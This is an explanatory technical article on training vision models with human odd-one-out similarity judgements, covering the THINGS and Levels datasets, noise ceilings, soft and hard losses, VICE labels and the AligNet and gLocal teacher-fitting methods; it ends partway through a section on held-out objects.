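# Human similarity judgements as a training signal: fitting a teacher model, distilling it into foundation models, and checking the result

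## What similarity judgements are and why models are trained on them

A similarity judgement is a person's assessment of how alike some things are. Psychologists have collected these judgements for decades to study indirectly how people organise what they know. They ask people to rate pairs, arrange pictures on a screen, or pick the odd one out of three items (an odd-one-out triplet). Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used the judgements to adjust neural networks, mostly ones that process images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case, AligNet, a method and dataset from Google DeepMind and several German research institutes.

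If asked to pick the odd one out from photographs of a green lizard, a dog and a leaf, most people would choose the leaf, since the other two are animals. A vision model may choose the dog, because the lizard and the leaf have similar colour and texture. This triplet is only an illustration, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same kind of error in ViT-B, a common image classifier (the base size of the Vision Transformer). In ViT-B, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) shows an actual trial with a fox, a starfish and a cat, in which most people choose the starfish and most vision models choose the cat.

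### Reading similarity off a model

A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, which we can treat as a point in space. ViT-B's list has 768 numbers. Suppose a toy model used only two, the first high for green, mottled surfaces and the second high for animals. In real networks, a single number rarely has such a clear meaning. The toy model might represent the lizard as (4, 2), the dog as (1, 3) and the leaf as (5, 0).

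The simplest measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Lizard and leaf give 4×5 + 2×0 = 20, lizard and dog give 10, and dog and leaf give 5. The model treats the pair with the highest dot product as the most similar and the remaining item, here the dog, as the odd one out. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two lists, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), so that only their direction matters. The three pairs then score 0.89, 0.71 and 0.32, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

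The two measures can disagree. Shortening the leaf's vector to (2, 0) lowers its dot product with the lizard to 8, below the 10 for lizard and dog, so the toy model now gives the human answer when scored by dot products, but the cosines stay the same. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used cosines because they nearly always agreed with people at least as well as dot products did. The AligNet paper defines its triplet scores with dot products, so raw scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

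A similarity matrix is a table of these figures for every pair of items. It covers three distinct pairs for three pictures, and about 1.7 million for the 1,854 images in THINGS, the large collection of human odd-one-out answers behind AligNet. Human ratings fill a matrix of the same shape, and researchers can then correlate the two. This approach gives each picture one fixed point, although people's sense of likeness shifts with context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) try to relax this simplification in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*.

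People also disagree with each other. Suppose 25 people see the lizard triplet, and 18 pick the leaf, 5 the dog and 2 the lizard. A hard label records only "leaf", while a soft label keeps the shares, 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. A model trained on the soft label therefore also learns that the dog is a more defensible answer than the lizard. Because people disagree, any model that gives one answer per triplet can match at most 18 of these 25 people, or 72%.

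The average of that limit over many triplets is the noise ceiling. The collectors of THINGS estimated it at 67.22% by showing people 1,000 random triplets, 25 times each. Muttenthaler and colleagues use that figure in the 2022 paper, while the AligNet paper uses 66.67%. The ceiling is this low because many random triplets have no obvious answer. Candelabra is clearly the odd one out beside cat and dog, but not beside knife and table. Chance is 33.3%, so a model that scores 50% is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

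### What pretrained models miss

A foundation model is a large model that is trained once on broad data and that others then reuse for many tasks. DINOv2, for example, learned from images without labels, and SigLIP learned to match images with their captions. Someone who wants to classify X-rays or pictures of birds can train a small classifier on either model's representations, so any oddity in how the model arranges images carries over into whatever people build on it.

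On THINGS triplets, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, agrees with people 34.92% of the time, barely better than guessing. DINOv2 reaches 51.24%, the highest of the unmodified models in the AligNet paper. Some of ViT-B's shortfall may come from the choice of layer. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary classifiers agree better with people at the final layer of class scores than at the layer before it, and the AligNet comparison uses the layer before. So 34.92% describes one set of similarities inside the network, which may well hold more information about animals and plants than those similarities show.

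THINGS can't show at what level models and people disagree. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that its triplets are drawn at random, so the three items usually have little in common and people mostly answer by broad category. The AligNet team therefore collected a second dataset, Levels, with usable answers from 473 people and three kinds of triplet: three images from different categories, three from the same category, and two from one category plus one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model, before any training on human judgements, matched the majority answer. The last row compares each person with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet.

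| | Three categories | One category | Two and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (classifier) | 36.10 | 46.04 | 88.73 |
| ViT-L (larger classifier) | 35.45 | 40.75 | 93.67 |
| SigLIP ViT-B (images and captions) | 46.88 | 53.44 | 81.96 |
| DINOv1 (unlabelled images) | 52.44 | 62.92 | 90.09 |
| DINOv2 (unlabelled images) | 57.38 | 57.72 | 89.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (multimodal language model) | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
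| One person against the others | 61.92 | 65.92 | 89.21 |

Muttenthaler and colleagues say that models capture local structure, the relations among close neighbours such as two dog breeds, but miss global structure, the relations between broad categories such as dogs and fish. The table supports the claim about global structure better than the one about local structure. ViT-B does about as well as a person at spotting which of three pictures belongs to a different class, but this is very close to what classifiers are trained to do. When all three pictures come from one category, it scores 46%, against 66% for people. This suggests that ViT-B can separate classes but does not order the members of a class the way people do. DINOv1 is the exception, coming within three points of the human figure.

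Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered in words after an instruction much like the one people saw, and it did about as well as a single person on broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues call such models especially weak at this level, but they are comparing them with their own aligned models, which score between 65.70% and 68.60%. Those scores can exceed the human row because a majority answer is steadier than any one person's. Asking a model a question is also a different measurement from taking similarities directly from its representations. The deficit is therefore best established for image models whose similarities are taken directly, which is also how many applications use them.

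A good classifier can relate dogs to fish badly because the usual training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is the same, mistaking a poodle for a terrier produces the same loss as mistaking it for a truck, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to place dogs nearer to fish than to trucks. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes of car but fails to capture what a car has in common with an airplane. The AligNet team suspected that this missing structure is partly why vision models lose accuracy when new images differ from the training images. If that is right, human judgements could supply the structure that labels leave out, and might make the model more useful as well as more like us.

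### Earlier attempts

The idea of correcting a network with human ratings is older than AligNet. In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) had 209 people rate the similarity of pairs of animal photographs from 0 to 10. They used 120 photographs and collected ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs. They compared these ratings with dot products from three image classifiers. The best of the three, VGG, explained 43% of the variance in the human ratings. Its similarities put zebras next to other zebras but lost most of the major divisions between kinds of animal, a problem AligNet also tries to correct.

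To fix this, they gave each number in the representation its own weight. The similarity of images i and j becomes s = Σ w_k f_ik f_jk, where f_ik is the kth number for image i and w_k is the weight on it. In the toy model, a weight of 0.25 on surface and 1 on animals lowers the similarity of lizard and leaf from 20 to 5, but that of lizard and dog only from 10 to 7, so the leaf becomes the odd one out. With weights fitted to the ratings, VGG explained 84% of the variance in pairs held out from the fitting. But a version of the reweighted features did worse than the originals on a separate task of telling 19 kinds of animal apart, scoring .89 compared with .94.

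A larger study by the same three researchers tested how well such weights generalise. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected 428,400 ratings over six sets of pictures. Reweighting raised the variance explained from 58% to 84% for animals and from 19% to 67% for furniture. Those tests held out pairs, but a picture in a test pair could still appear in a training pair. When no picture appeared in both, the figures fell to 74% and 35%. Weights fitted to fruit explained 14% of the variance for animals, far less than the original network did. Fitting all six sets at once doubled the variance explained from 30% to 60%, so the breadth of the judgements mattered a great deal.

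Correcting a model with one weight per feature is restrictive. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) note in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* that this makes most sense if each feature means something psychologically on its own. A full matrix of weights can mix features, but for VGG's 4,096 features it has about 16 million parameters, and there were too few human judgements to estimate them.

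THINGS eased the shortage. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million of its responses to study why some pretrained models agree with people more than others. Agreement was almost uncorrelated with ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of 0.099). It varied substantially with the training objective, little with the architecture, and not visibly with the number of parameters. Models trained on image–text pairs, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled images, generally did better. The AligNet figures also show no advantage for larger models among the three ImageNet classifiers, where the smallest has the highest THINGS score (39.28%) and the largest has the lowest (34.84%).

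The same team also fitted a full matrix of weights to each model. All the image–text models then scored between 60% and 61.5%, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to close the remaining gap, and that training might need some further form of supervision. This inference is reasonable for the models of 2022, but it extrapolates from the results and doesn't demonstrate a limit. The 2023 paper by Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues combined a fit to THINGS with a second objective that preserves each model's local structure. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) reports that this improved both agreement with people and performance on several vision tasks. The method still only transformed finished representations and did not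 change the network that produced them.

### From judgements to a trained model

The small number of images in THINGS makes it hard to change the network itself. Lampinen and Greff write that powerful vision models fine-tuned directly on THINGS both overfit to its images and forget much of what they could do before. AligNet avoids this through distillation, which means training one model (the student) to match the outputs or similarities of another (the teacher). If the teacher gives the lizard triplet the soft label 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08, training adjusts the student until its own three probabilities are close to those. A teacher can produce such labels for any picture, including pictures that no person has judged.

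Researchers first collect people's similarity judgements on a modest set of items. They then create a teacher by freezing a strong pretrained model and fitting a small transformation on top of it, so that its similarities predict the judgements. The teacher labels new triplets, ten million of them in AligNet's main experiments, drawn from ImageNet. Researchers use these machine-made labels, or pseudolabels, to train student models, all of whose weights can change. Finally, they test the students on new human judgements and on ordinary vision tasks. They also compare them with students whose teacher was not fitted to human judgements, since distillation from a strong model may help by itself. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), the fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than training the models from scratch.

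"Alignment" in this work means representational alignment, the degree to which a model's similarity judgements match people's. A model that always pairs the lizard with the dog, as people do, would get the same score whatever its goals.

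## Choosing a similarity task and collecting the judgements

A teacher model learns about people only from the answers that researchers collect. Those answers depend on the task, the wording of the question and, perhaps most of all, which pictures people see together.

### Five ways to ask about similarity

The largest collection of odd-one-out answers is THINGS. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people, about 380 each. The pictures show 1,854 nameable objects, one photograph each. Each answer gives two comparisons. Someone who picks the leaf as the odd one out from a lizard, a dog and a leaf finds the lizard and dog more similar to each other than either is to the leaf. The answer doesn't show whether the leaf is more similar to the lizard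 or to the dog, or by how much.

Researchers recover a graded similarity by pooling many triplets. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together as the third image varies. If the lizard and the dog appear with ten different third objects, and people reject the third object seven times, the similarity of the lizard and the dog is 0.7.

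In NIGHTS, the dataset behind the image-similarity model DreamSim, people see a reference image and choose which of two variants is closer to it. Each answer gives only one comparison, because people don't compare the variants with each other, and a guess is right half the time rather than a third of the time, as it would be with three options. *Core dimensions of human material perception* describes the same task with 600 photographs of materials. People judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. The answer therefore depends heavily on the alternative, even though people are asked only about similarity to the reference.

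A single trial can yield many more comparisons. Roads and Love built ImageNet-HSJ in 2021 from ImageNet's validation images. As Born and colleagues describe it, people see a grid of nine images and pick the two most like the query in the centre. Each chosen image must then be closer to the query than each of the six rejected ones, which makes twelve comparisons, all relative to the query. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets by combining the chosen pair with each rejected image, and these triplets make sense only if the query is taken into account. With a deer as the query, people grouped a dog with a horse-drawn cart and left out a canoe. A model that ignored the deer paired the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles.

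Ratings measure the strength of similarity directly. The 0-to-10 scale that Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths used can separate fairly alike from very alike, which a single choice can't. But people use scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, note that the odd-one-out task is robust to such differences. The number of ratings needed also grows quickly with the size of the set. Ten ratings per pair take 71,400 answers for 120 pictures, but about 17 million for the 1,854 objects in THINGS.

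Arranging pictures on a screen is faster. People move pictures around so that similar ones lie close together, and researchers read off the distance between every pair. One arrangement of 20 pictures gives 190 distances. Two 2019 studies, one by Cichy and colleagues and one by King and colleagues, used this method, and the AligNet team later tested its models on their data. A flat screen can't show every pattern of similarity, though. No more than three pictures can all lie equally far from each other, so someone who finds four things equally different has to distort the answer. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the instructions also asked for semantically meaningful clusters, which steers people towards what the objects are and away from how they look.

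Odd-one-out triplets seem a sensible default for training a teacher, because they avoid the problems of rating scales and convert easily into probabilities. Ratings and arrangements are useful as tests, since a model that has only learned a quirk of the triplet task should do worse on them.

### The wording of the question

Asking people to pick the odd one out doesn't specify in what respect it should differ. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* describes two experiments with the same 36 stimuli, in which 21 students chose the item that looked different and another 21 chose the one that was conceptually different. Given the lizard, the dog and the leaf, someone could reasonably choose the dog as the one that looks different and the leaf as the one that is conceptually different. So a vision model that pairs the lizard with the leaf makes a conceptual error,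 but not obviously a visual one.

Many studies let participants decide what counts as similar. *From photos to sketches* gave them no strategy, so that they could use any information that seemed relevant. The AligNet team told participants in Levels that they could judge by meaning or appearance, and showed them example triplets of increasing ambiguity with reasons for different answers. An open question probably captures everyday similarity better than a narrow one, but the answers mix several criteria in unknown proportions, and a teacher fitted to them will learn that mixture.

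### Why sampling decides what a model can learn

Similarity here means the chance that two objects stay together as the third varies, so it depends on which third objects people see. If the third object is usually a spanner or a cake, say, people will nearly always keep a lizard with a dog, and nearly always keep it with a gecko, so both pairs get a similarity close to 1. People's choices can show that the lizard is closer to the gecko only when the third object is also an animal.

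In THINGS, the third object is usually something like a spanner or a cake. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* notes that THINGS groups its objects into 27 high-level categories, such as vehicles, animals and food. If these were equally large, a random triplet would span three categories 89% of the time, and all three objects would share a category in fewer than 1 triplet in 700, or about 6,000 of the 4.7 million. The real categories differ in size, which raises the number of same-category triplets, but they should still be a small minority. Since each object has only one photograph, no triplet can contain two pictures of the same kind of object.

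Collecting more random triplets improves the fitted model only slowly. An earlier release of THINGS had 1.46 million answers, and its collectors fitted a model that describes each object with 49 numbers. Hebart and colleagues refitted the model to the full dataset and got 66 numbers per object. Accuracy on new triplets didn't improve (64.60% before, 64.13% after). The refitted model did predict similarity within categories better on seven of eight separate sets of ratings, so the added answers contained some fine detail. Hebart and colleagues suggest that future work should study similarity within categories, or differences between people, instead of collecting more random triplets.

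Levels does this by fixing the mix of triplets in advance. Triplets are coarse-grained (images from three categories), fine-grained (all from one category) or class-boundary (two from one category and one from another). All the images come from ImageNet, which has far more classes for dogs and birds than for most other things. To keep these from dominating, Levels groups the 1,000 classes into 717 superclasses and gives each superclass the same chance of selection. If 100 of the classes were dog breeds in a single superclass, a random ImageNet image would show a dog about one time in ten, but sampling by superclass would reduce that to one in 717.

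When a superclass had several classes, the team picked one and took all the images it needed from that class, so a fine-grained dog triplet shows three dogs of the same breed. None of the three triplet types is designed to compare different breeds, such as a poodle, a terrier and a spaniel, although Muttenthaler and colleagues give dog breeds as their example of local structure. A low fine-grained score may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model relates breeds to each other as people do.

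### How the Levels team collected its answers

The team recruited 508 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants read the instructions and did six practice trials, and they could repeat the instructions until they felt confident. Each person worked through 330 triplets in about 45 minutes, answering with the arrow keys. The software accepted answers from 1 to 15 seconds after the pictures appeared. The team prepared 450 sets of triplets and used 448 of them. Each triplet was placed in five sets, so Levels contains roughly 29,600 different triplets with five answers each. Some triplets have more than five answers because a server error gave 25 people the same set as someone else.

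To check that people were paying attention, the team mixed in 16 catch trials, which were class-boundary triplets on which everyone in a pilot study had agreed. Participants had to get at least 90% right, so two mistakes were enough for exclusion. Someone guessing at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The catch trials removed 19 people. Another nine ran out of time on more than ten trials, six had technical problems and one stopped early, which leaves 473 participants. But the catch trials only check attention on the easiest type of triplet, so a tired participant could pass them all while answering the harder ones carelessly.

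Response times give a rough idea of how hard people found each type of triplet. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who used response times as a stand-in for uncertainty, report medians of 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.07 for fine-grained ones and 3.25 for coarse-grained ones, in which people choose among three unrelated things. People also disagreed more on triplets they answered more slowly, with correlations of 0.44 for class-boundary, 0.36 for fine-grained and 0.33 for coarse-grained triplets. These correlations are modest, so response times can supplement repeated answers but not replace them.

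### What the judgements cost

The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of items. For 1,854 objects it is

1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6 ≈ 1.06 billion,

so the 4.7 million answers in THINGS cover at most 0.44% of them. That is less hopeless than it sounds. Every triplet contains three pairs, so each of the 1.7 million pairs appears about eight times on average, with different third objects. Eight appearances would give a noisy estimate for a single pair. But 66 numbers for each of 1,854 objects come to only about 122,000 numbers in total, and 4.7 million answers are plenty for fitting those.

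With a small set of objects, researchers can collect a judgement for every triplet. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* used 45 objects, which form 14,190 triplets. The researchers split these into 43 groups of 330, so 43 people could cover every triplet once.

Levels paid each participant £7.70 plus a bonus of £0.77 for 330 answers, or about 2.6 pence per answer. At that rate, 43 sessions would cost £364, while one answer to every THINGS triplet would cost about £27 million. Ten million answers, one for each machine-labelled triplet in AligNet's main experiments, would cost roughly £257,000 before the platform's fees and take more than 30,000 sessions and almost 23,000 hours of people's time. Collecting five answers per triplet, as Levels did, would raise the cost to about £1.3 million. A large company could afford this, but few university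 groups could, and they would have to pay again for every new domain.

### Computing the noise ceiling

To measure how much people agree, researchers need several people's answers to the same triplet. In the leave-one-out method, they remove one person's answer, find the majority answer among the others and check whether the two match. They repeat this for every person and average the results, first within each triplet and then over all triplets.

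Avitan and Golan write this as a formula. If T people judge a triplet and c_i of them choose picture i, the agreement for that triplet is

a = (1/T) Σ c_i v_i.

Here v_i is 1 if picture i still has the most votes after losing one, ½ or ⅓ if it then ties with one or two others, and 0 otherwise. Five answers can split in only five ways:

| Split of the five answers | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
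| 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 4, 1, 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 0% |

In the fourth row, removing one of the three majority votes leaves a 2–2 tie, so each of those three people counts as half a match. Agreement would be 60% if ties counted as full matches and zero if they counted as failures. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the leave-one-out method for Levels but don't give a rule for ties, which makes their ceilings a little hard to reproduce.

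A ceiling from five answers also tends to be too low. Suppose that 72% of a large population would choose the leaf, 20% the dog and 8% the lizard. As the number of answers grows, the leave-one-out agreement for this triplet approaches 72%. With five answers it averages 64%, because the other four answers sometimes have the wrong majority or none. So the Levels ceilings, such as 61.92% for coarse-grained triplets, are not directly comparable with the 67.8% that Avitan and Golan calculate for THINGS from 1,000 triplets with about 30 answers each.

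Hebart and colleagues also repeated some triplets with the same person. People gave the same answer in 86.34% of cases, compared with about 68% agreement between different people. The repeats came after only 16 to 20 other triplets, so some participants may have remembered their first answer, and the true consistency could be lower. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement in THINGS reflects stable differences between people rather than carelessness. Averaging over people removes those differences from the training signal.

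### Choices to record before collecting

Most of these choices are impossible to reconstruct from the answers alone, so researchers should write them down first:

- the items, the number of pictures per category, and the rule for combining them into trials;
- the exact question, including any examples in the instructions;
- everything else on the screen, such as a third object, a reference image or a full grid;
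- where the participants come from, who may take part, and which errors lead to exclusion;
- how many people answer each trial, whether anyone answers it twice, and how ties count.

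## Fitting a teacher model to the judgements

A teacher has to label pictures that no person has judged, so AligNet's teacher computes similarities from the pictures themselves. It uses a frozen vision model with a small fitted transformation on top.

### From representations to choice probabilities

If x is the frozen model's list of numbers for a picture, the teacher computes

x′ = Wx + b.

W is a square table of weights that can rescale and mix the numbers in x, and b shifts every picture by the same amount. The frozen model that Muttenthaler and colleagues use for AligNet produces 1,152 numbers per picture, so W has about 1.3 million weights.

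Suppose a toy model again has two numbers, one for green, mottled surfaces and one for animals. It represents the lizard as (2, 1), the dog as (0.2, 0.6) and the leaf as (1, 0). The dot products are then 2.0 for lizard and leaf, 1.0 for lizard and dog, and 0.2 for dog and leaf. A function called the softmax turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each similarity and dividing it by the sum of all three:

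q(lizard–leaf) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.2) = 7.39 / 11.33 = 0.65.

The other two pairs get 0.24 and 0.11, so before any fitting the toy model gives the dog a 65% chance of being the odd one out, the leaf 24% and the lizard 11%.

The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so their overall scale matters a lot. Dot products of 20, 10 and 5, as in the earlier toy model, would give the lizard-leaf pair a probability above 0.9999. Training a model to match images with captions doesn't necessarily produce similarities of the right scale for predicting human judgements, so the fit has to set the overall scale as well as the weight of each feature.

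### The hard loss and the soft loss

To fit W and b, researchers need a number that measures how badly the teacher predicts people. The hard loss uses the single answer that someone gave:

L_hard = −(1/n) Σ log q(the pair the person kept together).

Someone who picks the leaf as the odd one out keeps the lizard and the dog together. The toy model gave that pair a probability of 0.24, so the loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.43. Random guessing would give a lower loss of 1.10, because each pair would have a probability of one third. But if the next person picks the dog, the loss is only 0.43, and fitting to that answer alone would push the model further towards its mistake of pairing the lizard with the leaf. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the hard loss in 2022 to fit a W to each of their pretrained models.

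The soft loss compares the teacher's three probabilities with estimates of how often people would choose each pair. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and it is zero when they match:

L_soft = (1/n) Σ Σ p (log p − log q).

The inner sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet, and the outer sum runs over the triplets. Suppose people would keep the lizard with the leaf 15% of the time, the lizard with the dog 75% and the dog with the leaf 10%. The three terms are then −0.220, 0.855 and −0.008, and the loss for this triplet is their sum, about 0.63.

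Training changes each similarity in proportion to the gap q − p. For the lizard and the leaf, the gap is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, so their similarity goes down. For the lizard and the dog, it is −0.51, so their similarity goes up. The similarity between the dog and the leaf barely changes. In the toy model, halving the surface number and multiplying the animal number by 1.8 nearly closes these gaps. The similarities, in the same order, become 0.50, 2.04 and 0.05, the probabilities become 0.16, 0.74 and 0.10, and the loss drops below 0.001.

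With unlimited answers per triplet, the choice of loss would hardly matter, because both losses would be lowest at the same W. If a great many people judged this triplet, the average hard loss would be 1.36, which is the soft loss of 0.63 plus 0.73 from people's disagreement with each other. The 0.73 does not depend on W. With only one answer per triplet, the hard loss for the answer "leaf" keeps falling as the teacher's probability for "leaf" approaches 1, while the soft loss starts rising again once that probability passes 0.75. The soft loss therefore penalises the teacher for being more confident than people are.

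### Estimating people's probabilities with VICE

Most THINGS triplets were judged only once, so the 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10 can't come from counting answers. AligNet takes them from a second model, VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), which pools information across triplets. Each object in THINGS appears in more than 7,000 answers. If people usually group the lizard and the dog each with other animals, VICE can predict that they will group the two together, even if nobody judged that triplet.

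*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) gives each object its own list of numbers, without processing any pictures, and fits those numbers directly to the answers using the same dot products and softmax. It builds on SPoSE, the earlier 49-number model of the THINGS objects. No number may be negative, and most are close to zero. People could readily name what many of the numbers stood for, such as being an animal, being a tool or being made of metal.

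For each object and property, SPoSE stores one value, while VICE stores a mean and a spread, which is larger when the answers leave the value uncertain. VICE is a Bayesian model, so it starts from a prior assumption about the values and revises it using the data. Under this prior, a value is either very close to zero, because the property doesn't apply to the object, or anywhere in a wide range, because it does.

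To label a triplet, VICE draws a random value for each number according to its mean and spread, and replaces negative values with zero. It then computes the three probabilities, repeats the whole procedure and averages the results. Three draws for the invented triplet might look like this:

| | Lizard–leaf | Lizard–dog | Dog–leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Draw 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
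| Draw 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Average (the soft label) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The AligNet team averaged 50 draws, because that number predicted the THINGS validation answers best.

These soft labels are a model's estimates, and the soft loss can be low even where they are wrong. A label close to one third for each pair may mean that people disagree, or only that the objects' positions in VICE are uncertain. The second cause is probably minor in THINGS, which has thousands of answers per object, but it could matter in a smaller dataset. VICE also gives the lizard and the dog the same similarity whatever the third picture is. The teacher does too, so it can match VICE's labels perfectly and still miss any effect of context.

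There is some evidence that VICE's probability estimates are good. VICE predicts about 64% of THINGS answers, against a noise ceiling of 67.22%, and the AligNet paper describes it as remarkably good at predicting how much people disagree. But accuracy only measures whether VICE ranks the chosen pair highest. A more direct check would compare its probabilities with the shares of answers on the 1,000 triplets that many people judged. Avitan and Golan fit to the hard answers without VICE, then divide all similarities by one number, the temperature, chosen so that the model's simulated answers are as consistent as people's. This corrects the teacher's confidence on average, but not separately for each triplet.

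The VICE paper also gives a formula for planning a new dataset. To keep the gap between a model's error on its own training answers and its true error rate below ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to collect

n ≥ (m d log(k + 1) + log(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

answers to random triplets. Here m is the number of objects, d the number of values per object, and k the number of steps into which one can round each value without losing much accuracy. For 100 objects with 20 values each, and k = 6, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 195,000 answers, or roughly £5,000 at the rate the Levels team paid. The formula is cautious. For THINGS with 49 values per object it asks for 8.8 million answers, nearly twice as many as exist, although models fitted to THINGS already predict people well.

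The teacher uses the frozen vision model and W to compute similarities between new pictures. VICE can't serve as the teacher itself because it has no representation of pictures outside its training triplets.

### Keeping W close to the original model

The full objective for the AligNet teacher adds a penalty to the soft loss:

L_soft + λ ‖W − cI‖².

The identity matrix I leaves every point where it is, and cI multiplies all points by the same number c. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and cI, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

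The penalty is smallest when c is the mean of the diagonal entries of W, because the diagonal entries contribute Σ(W_kk − c)² and the off-diagonal entries contribute the same amount whatever c is. In the toy example the diagonal entries are 0.5 and 1.8, so c is 1.15 and the penalty is 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845. Changing the scale of the whole space is not penalised, which helps because the scale of the frozen model's similarities is probably wrong.

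A more common penalty is λ‖W‖², which pulls every weight towards zero. Suppose the toy model has a third number, for curly fur, which separates poodles from terriers. THINGS contains almost no comparisons between close relatives, so keeping this number would barely improve the fit to the human answers. The common penalty would shrink its weight to zero, and a poodle and a terrier that differed only in their fur would end up at the same point. The identity penalty would set the weight to 1.15, the average of the other two weights, and keep the breeds apart.

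Avitan and Golan found that a strong version of the common penalty can make the model agree with people less than the original model does. They also switched to pulling W towards a multiple of the identity matrix.

### gLocal and the cost of a purely global fit

Researchers had found this problem before AligNet. In 2023, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* compared several ways of fitting W to the hard THINGS answers. Fitting with the common penalty produces what the paper calls the naive transform. It raised agreement with people from 46.71% to 60.13% for CLIP ViT-L/14, an image–text model from OpenAI. But the model's average accuracy across six datasets, when learning new categories from five examples each, fell from 67.71% to 47.62%.

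The naive fit destroyed much of the local structure. Of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, only 12.2% kept the same nearest neighbour after the transformation. In the THINGS pictures, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between an otter and a warthog fell from 0.305 to 0.006, and between an otter and a rhinoceros from 0.327 to 0.007. The fitted model grouped all three as animals and lost nearly all other information about them. Pictures that were close together in the original model tended to match in pose, colour or the number of objects, but this tendency disappeared after the fit.

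The team's solution, gLocal, uses the identity penalty and adds a second loss that preserves local structure. For every ImageNet picture, it turns the cosine similarities to the other pictures into probabilities, once before the transformation and once after, and penalises any difference. The objective becomes

(1 − β) L_hard + β L_local + λ ‖W − cI‖².

A search over settings favoured β = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 for the CLIP models. All the fitting in the paper, including the search, took about 400 hours on a single graphics processor.

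With gLocal, CLIP ViT-L/14 kept almost all of its gain in agreement with people (60.05%) and learned from five examples slightly better than the original model did. The table also covers anomaly detection, the task of spotting pictures that don't belong to a given category. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates an anomalous picture as more anomalous than a normal one, so guessing gives 50.

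| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | Naive fit | Identity penalty only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from five examples (% correct) | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.92 | 69.91 |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.49 | 95.19 |

The naive fit did improve anomaly detection, both here and in one of the two other CLIP models for which the paper reports it. The identity penalty alone seems to have repaired most of the naive fit's damage. It preserved 73.7% of nearest neighbours, against 76.3% for gLocal, and across four CLIP models the two methods never differ by more than 0.6 points on either average. This makes it less surprising that AligNet dropped the local loss. The AligNet team reports that the identity penalty with soft labels works as well as gLocal on other tasks, and predicts human uncertainty better than the same penalty with hard answers.

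The benefits seem to depend on people's actual answers. When the researchers replaced each human choice with one of the two pictures the person had not chosen and fitted gLocal again, the CLIP models did slightly worse than the original models and much worse than those fitted to the real answers.

gLocal was much less successful with ImageNet classifiers. It generally lowered their anomaly detection scores, and on a set of scene photographs, VGG-16's accuracy after five examples per class fell from 37.12% to 29.89%. The researchers suspect that a linear transformation only works if the model already represents the concepts people use. This is plausible, since W can recombine the numbers in a representation but can't recover information that the frozen model has discarded.

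### Holding out objects as well as triplets

A teacher is only useful if it works on new pictures, and holding out some triplets at random doesn't test that. If the lizard photograph appears in thousands of training triplets, the fit can learn where to place that particular photograph, and the test triplets will contain it too. W is easily flexible enough for this, because a matrix of 1,152 by 1,152 weights can send 1,152 pictures (62% of those in THINGS) to any positions, provided no picture's list of numbers is a weighted sum of the others. The penalty limits this memorising but doesn't rule it out.

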